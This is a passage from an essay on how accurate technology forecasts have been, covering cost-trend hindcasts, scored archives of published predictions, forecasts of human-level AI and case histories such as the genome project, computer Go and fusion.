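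Most price records are too short to test on their own, but the formula also makes it possible to pool them. Dividing each error by K and by the effect of the horizon puts errors for, say, transistors and beer on the same scale. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made every forecast they could from six years of data at a time, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391.

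The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to good years tending to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. They add a parameter θ for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and the last part of the formula becomes

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

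Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology matched the size of the forecast errors at nearly all horizons. That value was chosen to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. But the same value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and the pooled errors also had the predicted distribution.

Forecasts from longer records were also more accurate, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record that Farmer and Lafond report in detail. If technologies often switched from one rate of progress to another, forecasts would get worse once the records included too much old data. Some of the cost trends did change abruptly, and the measured errors include those cases.

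### A worked example

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of cost to estimate a mean change μ of −0.10 and a standard deviation K of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead (τ = 10, m = 33), τ + τ²/m is 13.0. The fuller formula, which accounts for correlation between successive changes with θ = 0.63, gives 23.5 instead. Multiplying 23.5 by K² gives an expected squared error of 0.53 in log cost, or a standard deviation of 0.73.

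The central forecast is that the logarithm of the price falls by 1.0, which takes the price to $0.30, or 37% of its starting level. The 95% range is two standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying $0.30 by about 4.3 to get $0.07 and $1.29. There is about an 8% chance that modules cost more than they did at the start. The same calculation gives these results for other horizons.

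| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance that the price is $0.30 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 50% |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 | 81% |

The last column converts the cost forecast into a forecast date. Solar modules are a favourable case, with a long record and a steady trend, and the central estimate for reaching $0.30 is ten years. Even so, there is a one-in-seven chance that the price is that low after five years, and a one-in-five chance that it is still higher after twenty.

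Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly drift gives a rough error in years. For solar modules at ten years, one standard deviation is 0.73 ÷ 0.10, or about seven years. Transistors improved much faster, with a drift of −0.50, and had larger shocks, with a K of 0.24. Their date error, calculated the same way, is 2.3 years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally have more volatile costs, but on their fitted line volatility rises a little less than in proportion to the rate of improvement. Forecasts for faster-improving technologies therefore tend to be less certain about the cost in a given year but somewhat more certain about when the cost will reach a given level.

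These error estimates are probably a little too small for someone forecasting in real time. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond set aside include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They identified the 13 from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

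### Trends that speed up

Over longer periods, improvement in information technology has accelerated, whereas Farmer and Lafond assume that each technology keeps roughly the same average rate. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of performance in storing, transmitting and processing information. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century and span several generations of machine, for example from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. In all six, statistical tests rejected a constant exponential rate, and doubling times had shortened.

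Shrinking doubling times can make a forecast date much earlier. Suppose a technology needs 20 more doublings and the next one will take two years. At a constant rate, the wait is 40 years. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the wait is 26 years.

Extending the accelerating curve also has problems. In the same example, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into 40 years. The curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted has this property, and they note that no physical technology can follow it to the end. Two other curves also matched the data well. One switches once from one exponential rate to another, and in the other the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The three curves nearly coincide over the historical period but diverge widely afterwards.

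Nagy and colleagues did not run hindcasts on these curves, and they warn that a curve that describes the past well may not predict the future. But their evidence shows that a constant exponential can be a reasonable choice over two decades and a poor one over a century. In long-range forecasts for computing, it would have put dates too late.

### Sudden jumps

Some advances arrive far ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Five more clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years of progress, and another 48 departed from a trend in less robust ways.

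*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the George Washington Bridge as an example. The record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That jump equals over 130 years of progress if the record would have kept rising by the same number of metres each year, but a little under 60 years if it would have kept rising by the same percentage.

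The number of jumps also depends on the assumed curve. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped at least ten years ahead of the trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876, if the trend was linear or exponential. If the trend was a hyperbola, which accelerates throughout, no jump was that large.

Measuring a jump in hindsight also differs from testing a forecast. Korzekwa points out that the first transatlantic flight was about 500 years ahead of the trend in steamship crossing times, given what we now know about how steady that trend was. At the time, steamships seemed to be improving exponentially, so a forecaster would have expected fast crossings sooner and been wrong by much less.

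AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so its count cannot be used to estimate what fraction of all technologies have one. In some of these cases, progress jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend, so extrapolating that trend would have given a date that was too late.

Smaller bursts seem to be normal in at least one industry, electronic components. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million catalogue records from two electronics distributors to track the best components on sale. They studied 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance whenever the best level rose by a factor of at least 1.26 between observations. Most episodes of advance (78%) lasted a single year. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement over three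 years, though this figure is high partly because they chose only three-year periods that began with an advance.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast when the next advance would come for 204 capabilities. Adding data on competition between manufacturers and on the range of products for sale did not improve on forecasts from the history of the best level alone. It seems the long-run rate of improvement can be fairly predictable even when the timing of each step is not, which makes it hard to forecast when a technology will arrive if it is only one step away.

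### Experts and models in energy

Hindcasts show how far extrapolations miss, but comparing extrapolation with human judgment also requires people's forecasts of the same quantities. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The human forecasts came from expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give a range of possible future costs. The model forecasts used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, starting from various past years.

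The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research centre that took part, reports that the models' median forecast was also closer for five of the six technologies. Both experts and models underestimated progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six.

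Some of the models' advantage comes from their wider ranges, which are more likely to contain the outcome whether or not their centres are accurate. The experts gave narrower ranges, at least in the forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues also compared. Comparing medians is fairer, but only six technologies were compared. If the two approaches were equally good and the six tests were independent, there would still be an 11% chance that the models' medians were closer to the outcome in at least five of them. The tests were not really independent, because the same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

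Other evidence also suggests that experts tend to be too sure of their cost forecasts. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts have repeatedly found actual values outside the experts' ranges. The errors go in both directions. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, whereas wind power experts forecast costs that were too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, a follow-up to an earlier survey, found that experts expected lower costs than before, partly because costs had fallen so much in the five years between the surveys.

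The energy comparison tests expert opinion against explicit extrapolation, though the experts may also have relied on a trend. It doesn't test judgements of how much progress remains, because nobody asked the experts what fraction of the necessary progress the technology had already made.

The models that policymakers use to plan energy systems have also been too pessimistic about solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) argues that such models have systematically underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. If Wright's law holds, a model that projects too little solar construction will also project too little learning, and therefore too slow a fall in cost. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels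 and batteries.

Judgement can improve a model when data are scarce. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a cost record. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising, which the experts were in a good position to know. They then used the answers to choose a rate of improvement from the past rates of similar technologies. In a check on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%.

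### Which technologies the tests include

The technologies in these hindcasts had already succeeded well enough for someone to keep records of them. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and cost, which excludes any product that manufacturers abandoned early or never sold. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, a later paper that uses hindcasts to validate forecasts of how eight energy technologies spread, similarly includes only technologies whose capacity had been changing for the past five years in at least five countries. Error rates from such samples probably understate how wrong forecasts will be for a technology whose survival is still in doubt.

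The samples are also less varied than one might expect from the number of technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and most of the chemical records stop around 1972 because they come from a single book published that year. Products also change over time. A modern television does far more than an early one, so its price understates how much televisions have improved. Farmer and Lafond think better data would make the forecasts more accurate. If so, the flaws in the data partly offset the advantage of studying survivors.

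A larger limitation of all these tests is that they don't measure how well extrapolation predicts when a new technology will arrive, because every cost record begins after someone has made and priced the product. Solar cells had their first practical use on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, and the price record that Farmer and Lafond use for their forecast starts more than twenty years later. We can use that record to test how well a forecaster could have predicted cheap solar power, but a forecaster in 1930 who wanted to know when the first useful solar cell would appear had no prices to extrapolate.

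The hindcasts give a realistic idea of the error in extrapolating a trend when the milestone is measured on the same scale as the trend, such as solar power becoming as cheap as coal. None of them tests a guess about what a technology that doesn't exist yet will require, such as an amount of computing power, although archives of published predictions do include forecasts of when technologies would first arrive.

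## Scored collections of published forecasts

Unlike cost records, published predictions can be used to test forecasts of when a technology will first arrive. Several research groups have collected old predictions from reports, books and articles, checked what happened, and compared success rates by method, field and time horizon.

### The Tauri Group and BryceTech studies

The Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense, began the largest of these projects, and its forecasting team later became part of BryceTech. In the first round, researchers graded about 300 technology forecasts, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports the results. According to New Space Economy, researchers in a 2012 extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and established the outcomes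 of 1,055.

The graders counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of each forecast, and only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. According to the summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

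Fye and colleagues also found that expert sourcing, which collects specialists' opinions, produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A forecast can be right about an event but wrong about its date. Specialists know which goals are feasible and who is working on them, so much of what they expect happens. The date also depends on funding, production and demand, which a measured trend partly reflects but a judgement about technical problems may leave out.

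Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, which also covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, verified 435, and then dropped 12 with extreme errors. The table gives the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each.

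| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded (within 30%) | Event happened at all | Average date error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

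Forecasts based on quantitative trends again did better than experts' forecasts on timing, and the gap in success rates is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). But the earlier finding about whether events happen at all was reversed, with two thirds of the quantitative forecasts eventually coming true, compared with one third of the experts'.

The subjects of the forecasts may explain much of this. About half of the quantitative forecasts come from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and a growing city eventually passes almost any population forecast for it. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. They used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Comparing the two methods in this sample therefore mostly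 means comparing a few documents. The three documents that used quantitative trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, which vary more than the success rates of the five methods.

Two NASA documents from the 1970s allow a somewhat fairer comparison, since both forecast developments in space. Forecasts succeeded in 19 of 28 cases (68%) in the document that used quantitative trends, and in 15 of 37 (41%) in the one that used qualitative trends. A gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the forecasts were independent, but forecasts in the same document seldom are.

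Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time, but her test doesn't support this for experts. She tested whether each method's success rate was significantly below 21%. The experts' rate was 17%, which is not significantly lower, but that doesn't show that they did better than guessing.

The success rate in the 2018 study did not decline with horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The 30% rule allows three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a constant success rate means that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. Fye and colleagues' success rate fell sharply even with this allowance. The choice of documents may explain some of the difference, because Open Philanthropy picked ones whose authors seemed to have put in substantial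 effort and to know how hard the task was.

Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In the 2018 study, at least, this finding covers only the events that had happened, because the others have no date to compare. When the forecasts were graded, 187 of the 423 forecast events had not happened. Some of those 187 forecasts didn't predict an arrival, but all those that did were too early. Including them makes the sample lean towards optimism. That agrees better with *Futurism's Track Record*, in which Luke Muehlhauser, who later commissioned the 2018 study, gives his impression that futurists judge fairly well what will become feasible but often expect it too soon.

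Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study it had paid for, mainly because the graders treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 report predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the graders marked the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early. They also gave a date error of zero to many forecasts that something would not happen.

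### Which fields were easier to forecast

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had materialised. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

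Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts Albright assessed were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributed this to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in those two fields in 1967. This is indirect evidence for extrapolation, since it suggests that fields with a clear trend are easier to forecast. It doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener extrapolated, and Mullins classified their book under gaming and scenarios.

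Muehlhauser accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they should have considered each of the 100 more than 83% likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If they had put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on every item. Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being scored, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks this referred to their broad scenarios and not to the list.

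Another set of graded forecasts has a similar midpoint, but a different field scored highest. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a forecasting textbook, reports a median of 45% correct across fields, ranging from 18% of 22 forecasts about housing technology to 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials.

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much higher scores. They extracted 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in or around the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about direct-fire weapons scored lowest, at 0.50, and some of them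 contradicted each other. One source forecast no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others forecast lasers that could destroy aircraft.

The 76% in this study and the 14% for long forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study measure quite different things. Kott and Perconti required only that a working system exist somewhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had adopted it, so a system that appeared in 2005 counted as a full success. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have needed the system to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Their results are good evidence that informed people can name technologies that will exist in 25 years, but little evidence about whether they can predict when those technologies will appear.

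Some long-range judgements of dates have reportedly done well. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a project that forecasts the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. In its own validation studies, forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. Adoption is easier to date than invention, though, because a technology that is spreading already has a record. Kott and Perconti also cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which 13 of 18 yes-or-no forecasts for 2011 were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

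### Predicted dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To make these dates comparable, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

The data gave little support to the popular theory that predictors expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life. There was more support for another popular theory, that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. The proportions were similar for those labelled experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33), and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise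 seemed to add nothing.

AI Impacts later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column recording how each prediction was reached as one marking which predictions came from experts. The error doesn't affect the clustering at 16 to 25 years, which doesn't depend on those labels.

Clustering is a bad sign for the predictors as a group, because if they had been tracking a fixed date, the expected wait should have shrunk by a year every year. Some of them may still have been right. Someone who predicted a wait of 16 to 25 years in 2005 was predicting a date between 2021 and 2030. That period includes the end of 2028, by which Khoja gives even odds of a model passing his threshold. Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern of waits in the 15 predictions that had already failed. Failed predictions could hardly look very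 different, because a long forecast made recently has had no time to fail.

Armstrong and Sotala give a better reason to distrust these dates. Experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost none. They also distinguish progress through work and money ("grind") from progress that needs an unexpected idea ("insight"). Project managers can estimate grind reasonably well, and Moore's law may be an extreme case of it, but there is no comparable record of estimating insight. One of their examples of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It was then more than 150 years old, which they took as a hint that a solution was not imminent.

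Predictors who expected AI once computers matched the brain assumed that the remaining work was pure grind, requiring no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala object that these predictors often gave no argument for that assumption. Someone who judges how much progress remains by listing the missing insights avoids this mistake but still doesn't know how quickly to expect them.

### Kurzweil and other futurists

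Ray Kurzweil is the best-known extrapolator, and scores of his record vary widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, repeating Kurzweil's own claim, counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by a year or two, which together make 86%. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found 7% of them correct.

Volunteers recruited by Armstrong graded predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. They rated about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of his predictions for 2019, they rated 52% plainly false, and the false and weakly false together outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one.

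The longer horizon probably explains some of the decline, because an error in an assumed growth rate compounds over the years. The gap between 86% and 7% is harder to explain by horizon. The two graders may not have used exactly the same list, and Kurzweil gave credit for predictions that were a year or two out. Also, many of his predictions are about how people will use technology, so a grader has to decide whether a product that only some people use fulfils them.

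Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for assuming exponential or faster growth in almost everything, including things whose measured growth was slower. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu gives the actual rate at the time as 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with a trend that was roughly linear or flattening. Extrapolating the measured trend would have given a much more accurate forecast. By 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the same milestone by 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted.

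Computing is a less clear-cut case. Kurzweil argued that its growth rate was itself increasing. Luu replies that chip engineers at the time widely expected growth to slow, because shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Nagy and colleagues did find acceleration in information technology over more than a century, but a trend that fits a century of data can still give badly wrong forecasts for the next decade.

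The other futurists on Wikipedia's list also did poorly in Luu's grading. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and found most of John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. Dixon, who did best on the broad picture, extrapolated existing trends but exaggerated them less than the others did. Luu gave 50% to the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he credits with deep knowledge of his own industry, and 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's bold predictions. Luu chose these more accurate forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. A success rate like Caplan's also means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were, since someone who bets that unlikely things won't happen should usually win.

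Karnofsky is more generous in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), which looks at predictions by three science fiction writers, mostly for 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Isaac Asimov got about half right, including some non-obvious ones. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar rate, but his successes were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein was closer to 35%. Karnofsky thinks forecasts about AI today involve much more careful work, so he doesn't consider the comparison fair. He was also milder about Kurzweil. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, traces that view to two earlier analyses and says its writer would evaluate track records quite differently from Luu.

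Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly about what counts as a good success rate. A 50% success rate is poor for someone who claimed to be 90% sure, but may be excellent for someone making surprising predictions fifty years ahead. None of the forecasters they scored attached probabilities to most of their predictions, so the success rate alone can't show how good their forecasts were.

### Vague wording, discretion and missing forecasts

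In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that past forecasting exercises teach surprisingly little. The first reason he gives is imprecise wording. A 1964 study predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same study predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be.

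Graders can discard vague forecasts, interpret them or give partial credit, and each choice affects the score. Mullins discarded only 8 of her 769 forecasts for wording or form, but her team verified 57% of the remainder, and 41% of the verified forecasts required moderate or considerable interpretation. Her researchers suspected that they had misunderstood one forecast from the 1964 panel, which seemed to predict a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

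Using several graders shows how much discretion scoring involves but doesn't remove it. When Kott and Perconti's experts rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, most gave it full marks and one gave it zero. Kott and Perconti settled such cases by following the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable experts. Their results also depended on the scoring rule. The 81 forecasts they assessed scored 76% on average, 81% when they counted every forecast that was at least half true, and 89% when they asked only whether a forecast had pointed to a promising line of research.

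The problem is easier to prevent when someone makes the forecast. Open Philanthropy describes a method in which forecasters name judges in advance and predict what those judges will decide. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question about whether "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019. It named two people to settle the question and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. The method makes a vague question gradable, but the forecaster then has to predict the judges' decision as well as the technology.

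Careful grading also can't correct for forecasts that nobody kept or chose to include. People who believe in long-range forecasting tend to cite prescient predictions, while sceptics cite absurd ones. The press praised Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate, but in the fuller count that Karnofsky reports, about half were correct. Kott and Perconti note that their score ignores technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. Any score based on an archive of predictions has this limit.

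### How many forecasts judged remaining progress

None of these studies identifies any graded forecast as a judgement of remaining progress. Mullins sorted forecasts into seven methods, none of which is for estimates of how much of the work is done. Such judgements would most likely fall under expert sourcing, which accounts for 61 of her 435 verified forecasts, or 14%. Armstrong and Sotala list several ways of reaching a date for AI, including extrapolation and reliance on an expert's authority, but don't compare how well each performed. Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti's experts graded the predictions by field.

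The archives therefore give moderate support to extrapolation over expert opinion for predicting dates, but they group all kinds of opinion together. Experts who thought carefully about the remaining obstacles may have done better or worse than the others. In the 1964 Delphi study, for example, a respondent would have contributed only a year, whether they had counted the unsolved problems or simply guessed.

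## Case histories of single technologies

Histories of single technologies can partly explain why individual forecasts were right or wrong, which success rates don't show. The nine cases here are famous and include successes and failures for both methods. They illustrate how forecasts succeed or fail, but they cannot give a success rate for either method because they are not a random sample.

### Trends that reached the finish line

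The Human Genome Project, Kurzweil's favourite example of exponential progress, began in 1990 with a plan to finish in fifteen years. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes his account of the biochemists who doubted the plan. By his figures, they had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so the job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace. It would have taken a little over thirteen years if output doubled every year. The project finished in 2003, two years ahead of the plan, according to HumanProgress' *The fastest learning curve in history*.

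Actual progress was much less smooth. In 1998, about halfway through the planned fifteen years, the public project had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. That year the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company would sequence the genome in three years, and the public laboratories sped up in response. The first draft, announced on 26 June 2000 according to the Institute of Cancer Research, covered about 90% of the genome. That is at least four doublings in two years, though a rough draft is easier to produce than finished sequence. The 2003 version still lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, and researchers filled those gaps only in 2022.

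So the project was about halfway through in time when 1% of the sequence was done, but the case is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. Kurzweil's 2005 book tells the story after the event, and accounts of it differ. The personal blog akkartik.name (2007) has the project 1% finished after nine years, which would leave little more than a year before the draft. The same post credits a lucky break, shotgun sequencing, in which computers piece together the sequence from random fragments of DNA. The planners' judgment was also close. In the late 1980s they estimated that the work would take fifteen years at about $200 million a year, and they were off by only two years.

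Chess offers a cleaner test of extrapolation because Kasparov's rating gave programs a measurable target. Under the Elo rating system, players with equal ratings should each score half the available points in their games, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. Programs of the time gained a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing speed, so exponential growth in hardware speed produced steady growth in ratings. Russell and Norvig could therefore simply extend their plot to 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

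Judgements about computer chess have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes Kurzweil's remark that Kasparov scorned the state of computer chess in 1992, five years before he lost to a computer.

According to Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, early computer scientists assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess. But the successful programs mainly searched through possible moves, a technique with little use for most other intellectual work. So although extrapolation correctly predicted when a machine would reach the champion's rating, it gave no information about when machines would think.

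Go had a ranking system and a clear endpoint, yet forecasts made two years before a program beat a top player without a handicap were about eight years too late. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, told Wired that spring that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years away. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) noted that programs had been gaining about one rank a year and extrapolated that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

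Trend extrapolation was as wrong about Go as expert judgement was, though the case is usually told as a failure of judgement. Forecasters extrapolated from the ranks of programs that chose moves by playing out thousands of random games. DeepMind added neural networks trained on human games and self-play, and the resulting programs improved much faster. Coulom may well have reached his judgement by extending the same trend, in which case the two forecasts were not independent.

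### Trends that stalled

The speed record for piloted jet aircraft rose for some twenty years and then levelled off. A British Gloster Meteor set a record of 976 km/h in 1945, and an American YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, so the record doubled about every 11 years. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a record of about 6,600 km/h by 1976 and 28,000 km/h, the speed of an orbiting satellite, around 2000. The SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, and its record still stands.

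Higher speeds were physically possible, as the rocket-powered X-15 had shown by flying more than twice as fast in 1967. But a jet engine that works at such speeds is hard to build, and buyers for faster aircraft never appeared. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have foreseen the first obstacle and a good economist the second. That is easier to say in hindsight. American aviation officials in the 1960s expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service.

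Fusion researchers had a longer and steeper trend. To get useful energy from fusion, they must heat a gas until its atoms lose their electrons and form a plasma, then keep it hot and dense for long enough. The triple product combines these requirements:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

One measure of progress toward fusion power is the triple product, which multiplies the plasma's density, temperature and energy confinement time (roughly how long the plasma takes to cool once the heating stops). *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019) puts the level a power plant needs at about 5 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects records for machines including tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped and hold the plasma with magnetic fields. The best tokamak value rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in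 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, doubling every 1.7 years. At that pace, tokamaks would have reached the power-plant level in 1999.

No tokamak had beaten the 1995 record by 2025. Physics World's *Controlled fusion* (2004) still described fusion performance as doubling every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip, when the record was almost nine years old. An average over the whole period since the 1960s can hide that a trend has stopped. The same article gave 2015 as the expected start date for ITER, a much larger international tokamak. Wurzel and Hsu list projected dates of 2039 for ITER's results and 2027 for those of SPARC, a smaller private machine.

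An earlier extrapolation, made in 1976, would have missed by more. The best tokamak value had risen 160-fold in the previous seven years, doubling about once a year, and extending that trend would have predicted reaching the power-plant level around 1986. Growth slowed well before the record stopped rising.

The triple product grew exponentially partly because tokamaks got larger, and larger tokamaks keep their heat longer. Wurzel notes that size raises both the triple product and the cost, and puts the cost of ITER at more than $25 billion. The exponential growth therefore depended on governments agreeing to pay for ever larger machines, and a forecaster could not have told from the plot of the triple product that they might stop.

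People close to the work did not give more accurate dates, at least if we ignore the conditions they attached. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, described five levels of effort and gave a date for a demonstration power plant under each.

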